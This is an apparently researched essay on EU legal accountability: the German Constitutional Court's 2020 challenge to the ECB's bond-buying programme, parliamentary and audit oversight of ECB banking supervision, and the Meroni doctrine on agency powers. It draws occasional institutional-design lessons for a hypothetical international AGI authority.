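Under the EU treaties, the Court of Justice of the EU, in Luxembourg, decides whether the ECB has kept to its mandate. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in Karlsruhe, claims a limited right to review those rulings. On 5 May 2020 the German court refused for the first time to follow a judgment of the Court of Justice, and held that the ECB had exceeded its powers in a programme that had bought more than €2 trillion of public debt.

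### Why a national court reviews a European bank

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, gives citizens a vote for the Bundestag, the federal parliament. The Constitutional Court reads this as a right to live only under public power that citizens can authorise and influence. The EU has power in Germany because the Bundestag approved the EU treaties by statute, and under the principle of conferral, the treaties let the EU do only what its member states have assigned to it. If an EU body goes further, no one elected by German voters has agreed to it. The court considers such an act ultra vires (beyond the powers legally conferred) and holds that German ministries, courts and the Bundesbank, the national central bank, must not apply it.

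The court holds that the German constitution forbids the Bundestag to let the EU extend its own powers. The Bundestag can instead approve a treaty amendment, which returns the decision to elected representatives.

The court reviews the ECB more strictly because the bank is independent. It accepts that the bank needs freedom from politicians when it uses its powers, but not when it decides how far those powers extend. Central bankers have less democratic backing than ministers, so the court wants judges to read the bank's mandate narrowly and fully review whether the bank stays within it.

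The court recognises that EU law would soon differ from one country to the next if any country's judges could readily strike down EU acts, but that EU institutions could in effect amend the treaties by interpreting them if no country's judges could. It therefore set a high threshold for rejecting an EU act, which the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020) restates. The EU body must have obviously exceeded its powers, and the excess must shift power significantly away from the member states, usually because it would have needed a treaty amendment. German judges must accept the Court of Justice's interpretation, even when there are weighty arguments against it, unless it is so hard to follow that it is objectively arbitrary.

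Nobody can sue the ECB in the German Constitutional Court, so a citizen can only complain there that the German government and the Bundestag failed to act against it. In one of the four cases behind the 2020 judgment, 1,734 people filed such a complaint together.

### The programme of 2012 and the first truce

In the summer of 2012, investors were demanding high interest from Spain and Italy, partly because they feared that the euro would break up. In September the ECB announced Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), under which it could buy the bonds of a euro country that had accepted a rescue programme. It set no limit in advance on how much it could buy. Interest rates fell, and the ECB never bought a bond under OMT.

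The ECB would have bought the bonds on the secondary market, where investors trade bonds that governments have already sold. The wording of the ban on monetary financing does not prohibit such purchases. But if investors are certain that the ECB will buy a bond from them the next day, the purchase has much the same effect as lending to the government.

Peter Gauweiler, a conservative member of the Bundestag, was among those who challenged OMT before the German Constitutional Court. In January 2014 the court asked the Court of Justice for a ruling for the first time, and made clear that it thought the ECB had gone too far. Judge Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff dissented, finding it democratically questionable for a few German judges to make a decision with incalculable consequences for the whole euro area. *The Ultra Vires Ruling* (2020), a critique of the German court's later judgment, cites her dissent.

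The Court of Justice upheld OMT in *Gauweiler* in June 2015. It held that a measure counts as monetary policy mainly because of its aim and the tools it uses, even if it indirectly affects the wider economy. The court required purchases to be proportionate to their aim. It also required the ECB to keep sellers uncertain about whether it would buy, for example by not announcing particular purchases beforehand and by waiting for some time after a government issued a bond before buying it.

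In June 2016 the German court accepted this ruling and relied on its conditions. But it complained that the Court of Justice had taken the ECB's stated aim as fact without testing the assumptions behind it. In the German court's view, EU bodies with both wide discretion and light judicial review can decide for themselves how much power they have.

### Two trillion euros of government bonds

By then the ECB was running a much larger programme, the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP). It announced the PSPP in January 2015, when inflation was well below the bank's aim of just under 2% and it feared deflation, a general fall in prices. The ECB and the national central banks bought government bonds with newly created money. Such purchases push interest rates down and leave banks with more cash, so households and firms borrow and spend more and prices rise.

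The PSPP was the largest part of a wider asset purchase programme, which also covered company debt. The pace of the whole programme changed several times:

| Period | Average net purchases per month |
|---|---|
| March 2015 to March 2016 | €60 billion |
| April 2016 to March 2017 | €80 billion |
| April to December 2017 | €60 billion |
| January to September 2018 | €30 billion |
| October to December 2018 | €15 billion |
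| January to October 2019 | None, but the central banks replaced bonds that matured |
| From November 2019 | €20 billion |

The ECB had originally planned to buy securities until September 2016. By 8 November 2019 the central banks had bought €2,088 billion of securities under the PSPP, 82% of the total bought under the wider programme.

Several rules limited the purchases. The central banks could hold no more than a third of any one government bond issue. They had to divide their purchases between countries according to each country's share in the ECB's capital, so they could not favour a government in trouble. Bonds generally needed a minimum credit rating, and the banks had to wait for a period the ECB kept secret before buying newly issued ones. Each national central bank bought its own country's bonds and bore any losses on them, and the banks shared the risk on only a fifth of all purchases.

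The ECB could change these rules itself, and it did. In November 2015 it raised the ceiling from a quarter to one-third. In 2017 it began accepting some bonds with only a year left to run and allowed purchases at yields below its own deposit rate.

New complainants argued that a programme of this size was economic policy, which the treaties leave to the member states. In July 2017 the German court again referred questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which upheld the programme in *Weiss* in December 2018. The Court of Justice reasoned that monetary policy always works through interest rates and the terms on which banks and governments borrow. If the ECB could not adopt measures whose economic effects it foresaw, the court said, it could not use the tools that the treaties gave it.

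The Court of Justice then reviewed the proportionality of the PSPP, but only for obvious errors. It found the programme suitable because studies and the practice of other central banks suggested that large bond purchases could raise inflation. It found the programme necessary because lower interest rates or purchases of private debt would not have been enough, and nothing showed that a smaller programme would have worked as well. The Court also said that the ECB had weighed the interests involved, but the only interest the Court discussed in any detail was protection against losses.

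### The judgment of 5 May 2020

The German court held a two-day hearing in July 2019. The ECB answered questions in writing beforehand and chose not to attend. The judges decided by seven votes to one, and their reasoning ran as follows:

1. EU law requires every EU measure to be proportionate. In German law this means that the measure must be suitable for its aim, that no milder measure would do, and that the harm must not outweigh the benefit.
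2. The Court of Justice left out most of the last test. It did not weigh the programme's effects on matters such as public debt, savings, pensions and house prices.
3. Without that test, judges cannot separate monetary from economic policy. The ECB could adopt almost any economic policy by naming an inflation aim, even if the benefit was slight and the damage large.
4. The Court of Justice looks at actual effects in almost every other field, including discrimination, trade in goods and state aid. It gave no reason for treating the ECB differently.
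5. Its review was therefore "not comprehensible", and it had exceeded its own mandate as a court. To this extent its judgment did not bind anyone in Germany.
6. The German judges then examined the ECB's decisions themselves. They found statements that inflation was still below the aim and that no milder measure was available, but no forecast of the economic effects and no attempt to weigh them.

The Federal Constitutional Court's press release *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020) gives examples of effects the ECB should have weighed. The programme let governments borrow much more cheaply and let commercial banks improve their finances by passing risky bonds to the central banks. It also reduced savers' income and kept firms in business that would otherwise have failed. The court feared that a long programme would make the central banks dependent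 on national politics, because they could no longer end it without endangering the euro.

The court said that nobody could tell whether the programme did more harm than good until the ECB explained itself. It also accepted the Court of Justice's view that the PSPP was not monetary financing, although it thought several of the safeguards were largely ineffective. It relied mainly on the one-third ceiling and the division of purchases by capital share.

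The court ordered the German government and the Bundestag to press the ECB for a proper assessment. The Bundesbank could take part in the programme for up to three more months. It then had to stop buying and plan the sale of its bonds, possibly over a long period, unless the Governing Council adopted a new decision showing with clear reasons that the economic effects were not disproportionate to the monetary aim. The Bundesbank made 26.4% of the national central banks' purchases. If it had left, purchases would no longer have followed the capital shares, and the programme would have lost one of the two safeguards that the court itself considered decisive.

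Three days later the Court of Justice responded that only it could rule that an EU institution had broken EU law, according to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB’s Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*.

### Documents in the Secret Records Office

The ECB met the demand without answering the court directly. At its meeting on 3 and 4 June 2020, the Governing Council discussed the costs and benefits of its purchases, including the risk that governments would come to rely on them. It concluded that the purchases had done much to support growth and inflation, and continued them. On 24 June it allowed the Bundesbank to give confidential papers to the German government, and the next day it published an account of the meeting.

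According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 29 April 2021* (2021), the finance ministry received eight ECB documents on 26 June 2020 and sent them to the Bundestag the same day, with a letter that already declared the assessment sufficient. Members could read them that weekend in the Bundestag's Secret Records Office. Several of the documents were declassified on 29 June. On 2 July the Bundestag resolved by a broad majority that the ECB had met the court's requirements. The right-wing AfD voted against the resolution, and the left-wing Die Linke abstained. Four members from the parties that had proposed it objected in writing that the papers were in English, partly secret and inadequate.

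Parliament's committees also questioned the president of the Bundesbank and held a public hearing on the judgment. This was more scrutiny than national parliaments had given the ECB's lending decisions during the euro crisis, but members had less than a week to study the papers on which they voted.

The complainants asked to see the documents and were refused. In August 2020 they asked the court to enforce its judgment, and the Bundesbank announced that it would continue buying bonds. The campaign group Bündnis Bürgerwille complained in *Alliance Citizens' Will regrets decision of the Federal Constitutional Court* (2021) that most of the papers were secret and that even the judges had not seen them. The Bundesbank told one complainant that the ECB had classified three documents, so "most" may be an exaggeration.

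The court rejected the applications on 29 April 2021. It held that an enforcement order could not deal with steps taken after the original judgment, and that the complainants could bring a new case. It also said that the government and the Bundestag had wide freedom to choose how to respond, and would have failed in their duty only if they had done nothing or something plainly inadequate. The court did not decide whether the ECB's assessment met the legal standard in every respect (Federal Constitutional Court, *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution*, 2021).

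The German judges had criticised the Court of Justice for checking only for obvious errors, but their own review was similarly limited to obvious failures. They could defend this because they were deferring to an elected parliament, whereas the Court of Justice had deferred to a central bank. Still, no court examined the reasons the ECB had supplied, and the complainants who had won the case could not read all of them.

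On 9 June 2021, more than a year after the ruling, the European Commission sent Germany a formal notice. This was the first step in an infringement case, through which the Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice for breaking EU law, and it could have ended in fines. Euronews' *Brussels begins legal action against Germany over controversial ECB ruling* (2021) reported that the Commission accused Germany of violating several principles of EU law, including primacy, the rule that EU law prevails over national law.

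The Commission closed its infringement case against Germany on 2 December 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Karlsruhe Court ruling on ECB ‘quantitative easing’*. The Commission's reason, quoted in EU Law Live's *PSPP*, was that Germany had given "very strong commitments". According to a copy of the Commission's statement in IEU Monitoring's *Primacy of EU law*, the German government had formally recognised the primacy of EU law and the authority of the Court of Justice, and promised to use all the means at its disposal to avoid another ultra vires finding. It is hard to see what those means could be, since a German government cannot instruct the judges in Karlsruhe.

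The Commission did not publish the exchange of letters with its announcement. In *Letter of formal notice and response*, Wachowiec (2021) requested the letters for a Polish civic organisation on the day the case closed. The Commission's lawyers extended their deadline and sent the letters early the next year.

### One country's judges and everyone's currency

The German judges can bind only German officials, but a quarter of the programme depended on those officials. Their ruling could therefore have changed borrowing costs in Portugal or Finland, where people elect neither the Bundestag nor the politicians who choose the judges. Critics can use the German court's democratic argument against it, because the representatives of voters in every member state, including Germany, approved the treaty that gave the job of interpretation to a common court. Rocha, in a guide to the infringement case,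 noted that the German court declared the *Weiss* judgment ultra vires without referring the matter back to Luxembourg. A second reference would have given the Court of Justice a chance to supply the missing reasoning, and it is hard to find a good reason for skipping it.

The court replies that the EU is not a federal state, that the member states remain the "Masters of the Treaties", and that a body has no real limits if its only judge always agrees with it. This is a stronger reason for having some outside check than for letting one country's court provide it, as the German court concedes when it says that such cases must remain rare.

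The Commission also called the ruling "a dangerous precedent", both for the German court and for the highest courts of other countries, as quoted in Brussels Report's *Primacy of EU law is being undermined* (2021). Poland's government was then in conflict with the EU over the independence of Polish judges, and its prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, had praised the German judgment. In October 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled, at his request, that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution. The Commission opened a case against Poland in December, less than three weeks after it had closed the German one.

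The German judgment probably did not cause the Polish one. Czech and Danish courts had refused to follow the Court of Justice in 2012 and 2016, so the idea was not new, and the Polish government had its own motives. The German court also ruled against its own government, which then spent a year and a half repairing the damage, whereas the Polish tribunal gave its prime minister the ruling he had asked for. But a legal doctrine cannot be reserved for well-meaning governments. After 2020, anyone in Warsaw who defended the Court of Justice's authority had to explain why the German court had ignored it.

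The German court has been cautious since then. In April 2021 it refused to block the law ratifying the financing of the EU's pandemic recovery fund (Federal Constitutional Court, *Unsuccessful application for preliminary injunction*, 2021). In December 2022 it rejected the complaints against that law.

Economists mainly object to the line the court wanted to draw between monetary and economic policy. A central bank raises inflation by making borrowing cheaper, so harm to savers is part of how the policy works, and buying €2 trillion of government bonds inevitably helps governments. If a measure stops being monetary policy when its economic effects are large, the ECB loses its strongest tools in the worst crises. The court's remedy can also look odd, because the court thought the bank had strayed into economic policy yet told unelected central bankers to weigh house prices against pensions.

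The German court said that a bank without an economic mandate can still take economic effects into account, and it neither forbade such effects nor set a maximum for them. The ECB keeps its choice of policy but has to explain publicly what it expects the policy to cost and who will bear that cost. This seems a modest duty for an unelected institution, and the June 2020 meeting suggests that the ECB could fulfil it in a month. When the bank revised its strategy in July 2021, it said that it would evaluate the proportionality of its decisions and their possible side effects. The German judgment may have encouraged this, although the ECB had started its strategy review in January 2020, before the judges ruled.

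### When the body's own court defers

The Court of Justice's restraint was understandable, since its judges are not economists and the ECB knows far more about inflation than they do. But because it declined to examine whether the bank had weighed the programme's drawbacks, that question was left to the German Constitutional Court, which had no power to correct the ECB and could only order German officials to stop cooperating. The three-month deadline made such an order a threat to the whole system, and the threat ended when German politicians accepted documents that the public could not fully read.

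An AGI authority would risk the same sequence if its tribunal upheld every decision that was not obviously mistaken, and judges who cannot evaluate an AI system themselves would be tempted to do that. Suppose a company loses its licence, the tribunal defers to the authority's experts, and the highest court in the company's home country then forbids national officials to enforce the decision. If that country hosts a large share of the world's AI data centres, the authority's limits fail everywhere, because other countries will not hold back their own companies while a rival goes ahead. A tribunal with its own technical staff, access to the secret evidence and a duty to test the authority's reasons would give national judges less excuse to step in.

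## How the European Central Bank answers for its supervision of banks

The German judgment of 2020 concerned monetary policy, for which the ECB answers to parliaments mainly by explaining itself. Lawmakers attached stricter duties to its banking supervision from the start. Since 4 November 2014 the ECB has supervised the largest banks in the euro area through the Single Supervisory Mechanism, which consists of the ECB and the national bank supervisors. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013* (2013) established the mechanism.

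The ECB grants banking licences and can withdraw them. It approves purchases of large stakes in banks, inspects banks, and can order them to hold more capital. It can fine a bank up to a tenth of its annual turnover. By 2023 it directly supervised 110 banks, which held almost 82% of the banking assets in the 20 euro countries and Bulgaria, according to the European Court of Auditors' *ECB supervision of banks' credit risk needs improvement* (2023). National supervisors oversee the smaller banks and provide much of the staff for the ECB-led teams at the large ones. They also remain responsible for consumer protection and for fighting money laundering.

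### Why supervision came with stricter duties

In June 2012 euro-area leaders decided to create a common supervisor, so that failing banks would no longer damage the finances of the governments that rescued them, as they had in Ireland. The EU treaties already allowed governments to give the ECB "specific tasks" in supervision, so no treaty amendment was needed.

The lawmakers reasoned that a supervisor's decisions can hurt a country's public finances and a bank's customers and employees. The decisions also concern named firms, so a mistake has an identifiable victim. In supervision, the ECB applies rules that elected legislators wrote. The political scientist Adina Maricut-Akbik argues in *Overseeing the European Central Bank in Banking Supervision* that these rules leave the ECB less discretion than it has in monetary policy and let Parliament check whether it has followed the law.

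Parliament had only a right to be consulted on the regulation, but it used the consultation to bargain. Agence Europe reported that in September 2013 the ECB accepted Parliament's demand for "a comprehensive and meaningful record" of the new supervisory body's proceedings. The *Interinstitutional Agreement between the European Parliament and the European Central Bank* (2013) includes that promise and adds detail to the regulation's general duties.

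### A chair whom Parliament can reject

A Supervisory Board prepares the decisions. It consists of a chair, a vice-chair, four representatives of the ECB and one supervisor from each participating country. The chair serves a single five-year term. The ECB runs an open selection, shows Parliament's economic affairs committee a shortlist of at least two candidates, and proposes one. Parliament holds a public hearing and votes. If it approves, the ministers in the EU Council appoint the candidate by qualified majority. If it rejects the candidate, the ECB must choose again, from the same applicants or new ones.

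The chair can be removed for serious misconduct, or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job, through the same three steps. Only the ECB can begin the process. If Parliament or the EU Council tells the ECB that it thinks there are grounds for removal, the ECB must give its view in writing within four weeks, but it does not have to propose removal.

Parliament can reject a proposed chair of the Supervisory Board, but it has no veto over appointments to the Governing Council, which formally makes the decisions on banks. The Supervisory Board sends its drafts to the Governing Council, which has up to ten working days to object, or 48 hours in an emergency. If it does not object, the draft takes effect. The regulation could not remove the Governing Council's final say, because the treaties put it at the top of the ECB. When the Governing Council objects to a draft, the ECB's president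 must tell the committee's chair why.

| Question | Monetary policy | Banking supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the mandate? | All member states, by treaty amendment | The EU Council, unanimously, after consulting Parliament and the ECB; Parliament and the Council jointly write most of the rules that banks must follow |
| Who appoints and removes? | Heads of government appoint the Executive Board; only the Court of Justice can dismiss a member | The ECB proposes the chair's appointment or removal, Parliament approves, the EU Council decides |
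| Who sees the information? | Parliament's committee, in hearings; the public, in accounts of meetings | The committee, in hearings, written answers and a record of board meetings; its leaders, in confidence; auditors |
| Who can overrule or sue? | The EU courts, mostly in cases that national courts refer to them | The EU courts, after an optional internal review |
| Who can leave? | No country can leave only the euro | Euro countries cannot; other EU countries that joined by choice can |

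The responsible European Parliament committee holds at least two ordinary hearings a year with the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, and it can invite the chair to further meetings. The chair also presents an annual report to Parliament in public. Members may send written questions at any time, and the ECB must reply within five weeks. Both institutions publish the questions and answers. Parliament can also set up a committee of inquiry, which the ECB must assist.

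The committee's chair can request a confidential meeting on matters that may not be discussed in public. Only the chair and vice-chairs of the committee may attend, with two staff members. Nobody takes minutes or speaks to the press, and each participant signs a promise of secrecy for each meeting.

National parliaments have weaker rights than the European Parliament. They receive the ECB's annual report on supervision, may comment on it, and may ask the ECB for written answers. They can invite the chair or another member of the Supervisory Board to discuss banks in their own country, together with the national supervisor. The chair also answers to the Eurogroup, but the finance ministers keep those exchanges confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the ministers press the chair.

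### What members of Parliament ask

Maricut-Akbik tested the arrangement by reading every public exchange she could find from October 2013 to April 2018. Her sample of 283 letters and 13 hearings contained 706 questions. She sorted the questions by what members wanted from the ECB, and the answers by whether they addressed what was asked.

In 111 of the 706 questions, members wanted the ECB's opinion on something else, often a law they were drafting. Of the other 595, members requested information in 296 and reasons in 216. They asked the ECB to change a decision or practice in only 73, and asked for sanctions against somebody in ten. The ECB answered 335 of the 595 explicitly. For most of the rest, it gave a partial answer, promised to answer later or referred members to another authority.

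She found one case in which pressure from members changed what the ECB did. In late 2017 the ECB published draft guidance on how much money banks should put aside, from 1 January 2018, against new non-performing loans, which are loans that borrowers have stopped repaying as agreed. Members from several parties objected that the ECB was creating obligations that the law did not contain. Parliament's lawyers supplied arguments, and its president wrote to the ECB. Members also objected that banks would have to prove their provisions were adequate, when the supervisor should have to prove they were not. Danièle Nouy, the first chair of the Supervisory Board, conceded at a hearing that the wording needed work. The ECB revised the text and postponed its start to 1 April 2018.

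That success depended on a shared aim and on a legal argument that members could make without seeing any bank's files. Members had neither in the 2016 dispute over Deutsche Bank. The ECB had run a stress test, which estimates how much capital a bank would lose in a severe recession, and had let Deutsche Bank count the sale of its stake in a Chinese bank before the sale had gone through. The Financial Times reported this as special treatment. Members then sent nine letters, some of which copied sentences from the newspaper, and the ECB sent nearly the same reply to all of them. Nouy said that completing the sale was a formality and that Deutsche Bank had formally requested the exception, while other banks in a similar position had not. Many members were unconvinced at the next hearing but knew little more than the newspaper had reported.

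Some of the weakness is Parliament's fault. In *Holding the supervisor to account*, an earlier paper on the same years, Maricut-Akbik criticised members' choice of questions and the format of the hearings. Large political groups get most of the speaking time, the rules leave little room for follow-up questions, and members often ask about banks in their own countries. Members also gain little by spending months on one of the ECB's mistakes, as Follesdal and Hix would have predicted, because no opposition party can hope to replace the ECB's leaders.

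The Banif case shows another obstacle. This Portuguese bank failed in December 2015, shortly after the ECB limited its access to central bank money. Because Banif was small, Portugal's central bank supervised it. Nuno Melo, a Portuguese member, sent 12 letters about the ECB's part in the affair, and Nouy repeatedly directed him to Lisbon on the supervisory questions. That was legally correct, but the ECB had limited Banif's access as a central bank, and a hearing with the head of supervision is a poor place to ask about that. In all, the ECB gave 95 answers disclaiming responsibility for the matter raised.

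### What professional secrecy hides

Members asked most often about particular banks, which came up in 278 of the 706 questions. The ECB can say least about this subject because EU law binds supervisors to professional secrecy for life and generally lets them disclose confidential information only in summaries from which no bank can be identified. The ECB cited secrecy and gave no answer 24 times. Later it began to describe how it would treat any bank in similar circumstances, which is occasionally useful.

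There are good reasons for this secrecy. If depositors learn that a supervisor doubts their bank, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure the supervisor hoped to prevent. Banks also disclose more when they trust the supervisor to keep the information confidential. But American supervisors publish considerably more about individual banks than European ones do, so Europe's current level of secrecy is a choice.

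Parliament lacks a way to judge the ECB's performance as a bank supervisor. Maricut-Akbik asks how members or the public would know if the ECB were supervising well. Amtenbrink and Markakis, two lawyers who studied the exchanges between Parliament and the ECB, had also noted the lack of a clear yardstick. Formal confidential meetings could fill part of the gap, but an ECB official said in October 2018 that nobody had yet requested one. The committee's leading members did meet the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board in private before hearings, and reportedly used much tougher language there than in public. Because voters don't hear these arguments, they cannot reward or punish members for them.

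In *Can the European Parliament make the European Central Bank accountable?*, Maricut-Akbik proposes publishing supervisory decisions after a set time, or once the ECB has declared that a bank is failing. She doubts that this will happen soon, because it would require changes in the law and in the attitude of the ECB's leaders. The idea would suit an AGI authority better than a bank supervisor, because a bank may operate for a century and old doubts can still damage it, whereas an AI model's weaknesses are usually less dangerous to reveal once its developer has withdrawn it, unless the next model shares them.

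### The auditors and the withheld documents

The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending and management, could in principle examine on the public's behalf what the ECB keeps secret. But its first review of the ECB's banking supervision, *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016), reported that the ECB had refused to share documents the auditors needed. The ECB argued that the documents fell outside the auditors' remit under its statute, which lets them examine "the operational efficiency of the management of the ECB". Public Finance Focus' *Auditors claim ECB held back information for review of banking oversight* quotes Neven Mates, the member of the court responsible for the report, as saying the ECB withheld "many documents that we considered necessary". As a result, the auditors could only partly assess the efficiency of inspections and of much other supervisory work.

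Even so, they found things that Parliament's questions had not revealed. Inspection teams usually contained very few ECB staff, and in most cases a supervisor from the bank's home or host country led them. The Supervisory Board did not control its own budget or staff. The ECB had no public measure of whether its supervision worked.

In December 2017 the heads of the German and Dutch audit offices warned of "a risky gap", according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Risky audit gaps in banking supervision* (2017). They drew on a joint report in which several national audit offices complained that nobody outside the ECB was examining how it supervised banks. The public lost more oversight in some countries than in others when supervision moved to the ECB, because some national audit offices had never had the power to audit their national supervisor.

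The dispute ended in 2019, when the two institutions agreed in August on a memorandum that they were to sign in October. It lets the auditors obtain all the documents they need, according to the European Central Bank's *ECB and ECA agree Memorandum of Understanding* (2019). They may see sensitive information about individual banks only on the ECB's premises.

The first audit of the ECB's supervision under the new terms appeared in May 2023, more than six years after the complaint. The auditors studied ten banks with many bad loans. Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023) reported their findings that the ECB applied its rules inconsistently, took too long over capital decisions and was too lenient with the riskiest lenders. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that supervisors mostly apply fixed rules. The ECB conceded that it could have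 used its powers differently. But in *ECB's comments to Special report "EU supervision of banks' credit risk"* (2023), it called its approach the most efficient and effective, and pointed to the fall in bad loans. The auditors can recommend changes but cannot order them. Their audit nevertheless gave Parliament a finding about how the ECB treats weak banks, which four and a half years of letters had not produced.

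### One bank's case

A bank has more means of challenging a decision than a member of Parliament does. Unless the matter is urgent, the ECB must hear the bank before deciding. It must also let the bank see the file, except for confidential information, and give reasons for its decision. The bank then has a month to ask for a review by the Administrative Board of Review, five outside experts appointed by the ECB, who give an opinion within two months. The Supervisory Board must take the opinion into account, but it may propose the same decision again. The bank can also sue in the EU courts, with or without this review. The decision normally stays in force during a review or lawsuit. Anyone else can request a review or sue only if the decision concerns them directly and individually, which excludes most depositors and taxpayers.

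Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, or L-Bank, is a development bank owned by a German state. It had more than €30 billion in assets, the size above which the ECB normally supervises a bank directly. The rules allow an exception in "particular circumstances". L-Bank claimed one, arguing that its business carried so little risk that German supervisors could supervise it. In September 2014 the ECB refused. The review board found the refusal lawful, and in January 2015 the ECB replaced it with a new decision that also refused the exception.

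L-Bank then sued. The judges could examine whether the ECB had read the rule correctly, made an obvious error or given inadequate reasons. In May 2017 the EU's General Court held that L-Bank had to show that supervision by the ECB would be inappropriate, not just that national supervision would be sufficient. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 8 May 2019, four years and eight months after the ECB's first decision, which is longer than a bank that had lost its licence could realistically have waited.

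A few weeks later, L-Bank got what it wanted from the legislators. Parliament and the EU Council had amended the directive on bank capital, adding L-Bank to a list of development banks that the directive does not cover. The ECB does not supervise banks on that list, so its supervision of L-Bank ended.

### The German ruling of 2019

On 30 July 2019 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decided a complaint against the EU's banking union, which includes the common supervisor and a common system for winding up failed banks. The court accepted the arrangement on condition that the regulation on supervision is interpreted strictly. The treaty allows the ECB only specific tasks, and the court held that the regulation respects this limit because national authorities still supervise the smaller banks under their own powers. In the L-Bank case, however, the Court of Justice had described the ECB's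 power as exclusive, with national authorities carrying out part of the work. A note in *Democratic accountability in the banking union* records a debate among lawyers about whether the two rulings are consistent. The difference matters to the Bundestag because it has a better claim to question German officials about their own powers than about tasks they perform for the ECB.

The judges also held that independent supervisors weaken the link between voters and public power, and that this must be justified and compensated for. They found the compensation in judicial review and in the duty to report to the European and national parliaments. The evidence from Parliament's letters and hearings suggests that they overestimated this compensation. The reporting is regular and the answers are mostly serious, but Parliament won one change in four and a half years, which does not give voters much influence.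 The regulation has not changed since. The European Central Bank's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision* (2026), a compendium from August, still reprints the 2013 text as the basis of the system.

Parliament's power to reject a proposed chair makes supervision more accountable, because the next candidate has to persuade people whom the ECB did not choose. But Parliament has been most effective through legislation. No committee could have ordered the ECB to release L-Bank from its direct supervision, and giving committees that power would be dangerous, because members would be tempted to protect banks in their own countries. Parliament and the governments could change the rule for a whole class of banks, in public and by majority vote. There would be no legislature to change an AGI authority's rules unless its founders created one. They could put the thresholds and licensing conditions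 in a code that an assembly of member states can amend by majority, and leave each licence to officials whom nobody may instruct. If they put everything in the treaty, people who object to the authority's policy will be able to attend hearings but will have no realistic way to change the rules.

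## The Meroni doctrine and the limits on powers given to EU agencies

The Meroni doctrine, named after an Italian steel company, is a rule of EU law that keeps policy choices away from expert bodies but lets them apply choices that others have made. It governs the EU's agencies, which have their own staff and legal personality but are created by ordinary legislation. Chamon's *EU agencies* counted about 30 of them in 2010. The doctrine does not restrict the ECB's monetary policy, because the treaties assign that power to the bank.

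### A levy on scrap iron

In the 1950s the six countries of the European Coal and Steel Community, the EU's earliest forerunner, shared an executive called the High Authority. Their steelmakers were short of scrap iron, and imported scrap was expensive. To keep imports from raising scrap prices within the Community, the High Authority made all steel companies that used scrap share the extra cost of imports. It let two private-law bodies in Brussels run this system and set the rate each company had to pay.

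Meroni, a pair of medium-sized sister companies, did not pay the levy. In October 1956 the High Authority issued two enforceable orders for payment, and Meroni asked the Community's court to annul them, complaining that nobody had properly explained how the sum was calculated. Patrin (2021), in *Meroni Behind the Scenes*, studied the court's file after its archives opened and found another grievance that barely appears in the published documents. Meroni claimed that the levy was pushing small firms towards collapse and that big Italian steel companies dominated the Brussels bodies, which would mean that its competitors were helping to set what it was charged.

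The High Authority first replied that it adopted the Brussels figures "without being able to add anything thereto", and that explaining them would mean interfering in another body's powers. This left companies with nobody to sue, because they could not challenge the Brussels bodies directly and the High Authority disclaimed the reasoning behind its own orders. The High Authority later argued instead that the Brussels bodies only applied criteria it had already set. Patrin suspects that Alberto Trabucchi, a law professor who joined the defence in the summer of 1957, prompted the change. The judges largely ignored the new argument.

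Advocate General Karl Roemer advised the court to annul the orders because the arrangement took away the companies' legal protection. He did not object to delegation as such, provided that courts could review it. In June 1958 the court annulled the orders and went further than he had, laying down a general test, whose key paragraphs Patrin (2021) reproduces in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*. The test has five parts:

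1. An institution cannot delegate powers different from its own. The High Authority had to give reasons, publish data and answer in court, so its delegates had to do the same.
2. It may delegate only "clearly defined executive powers".
3. It must set objective criteria, so that a court can strictly review how the delegate uses those powers.
4. It may not delegate discretion so wide that the delegate could make economic policy. The delegate's choices would then replace the institution's own, which the court called "an actual transfer of responsibility".
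5. Keeping only a right to refuse approval does not prevent such a transfer.

The court reasoned that the treaty protected companies by dividing power among particular institutions, and that this protection would fail if those institutions handed their discretion to a body the treaty had not created. None of the parties had argued this. Patrin points out that the court could have annulled the orders simply because they gave no reasons.

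### Romano and the short-selling case

In *Romano* (1981), the court considered the exchange rate that a Belgian insurance body had applied to a migrant worker's Italian pension. A committee of national officials had decided which rate to use. The court held that the EU Council could not empower such a committee to adopt acts with the force of law, so the committee could advise national authorities but not bind them. Together, *Meroni* and *Romano* seemed to leave agencies little room to exercise judgement or issue general rules.

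Legislators still created agencies with considerable powers, and for decades no case forced the court to decide how far the doctrine applied to them. Britain brought such a case in 2012, challenging a regulation from that year that let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets agency, restrict or ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less. ESMA's measures took precedence over those of national regulators. According to European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (2014), Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen described the case as a chance to weigh the benefits of independent agencies against the risk of their becoming "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power". He recommended annulling the power, but mainly because he thought it went beyond the treaty article the legislators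 had relied on.

The court upheld the power in January 2014. ESMA's discretion was acceptable because the law surrounded it with conditions:

- ESMA could act only if there was a threat to the orderly working of markets or to the stability of the financial system, and only if national authorities had not dealt with it, as Stanley explains in *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets*.
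- The regulation listed the measures it could take and the factors it had to weigh, including whether a ban would do disproportionate harm to the market.
- The Commission had specified in further rules what counted as a threat.
- ESMA had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors dangers to the whole financial system, and notify national regulators.
- Its measures expired after three months unless it renewed them, and anyone directly affected could go to court.

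*United Kingdom v European Parliament and another* (2014), a WLR Daily law report, describes ESMA's powers as "precisely delineated". The court also distinguished ESMA, a public body created by the legislature, from the private bodies in *Meroni*. It avoided *Romano* by reasoning that agencies must be able to adopt general acts, because the treaties, as amended in 2009, let people challenge such acts.

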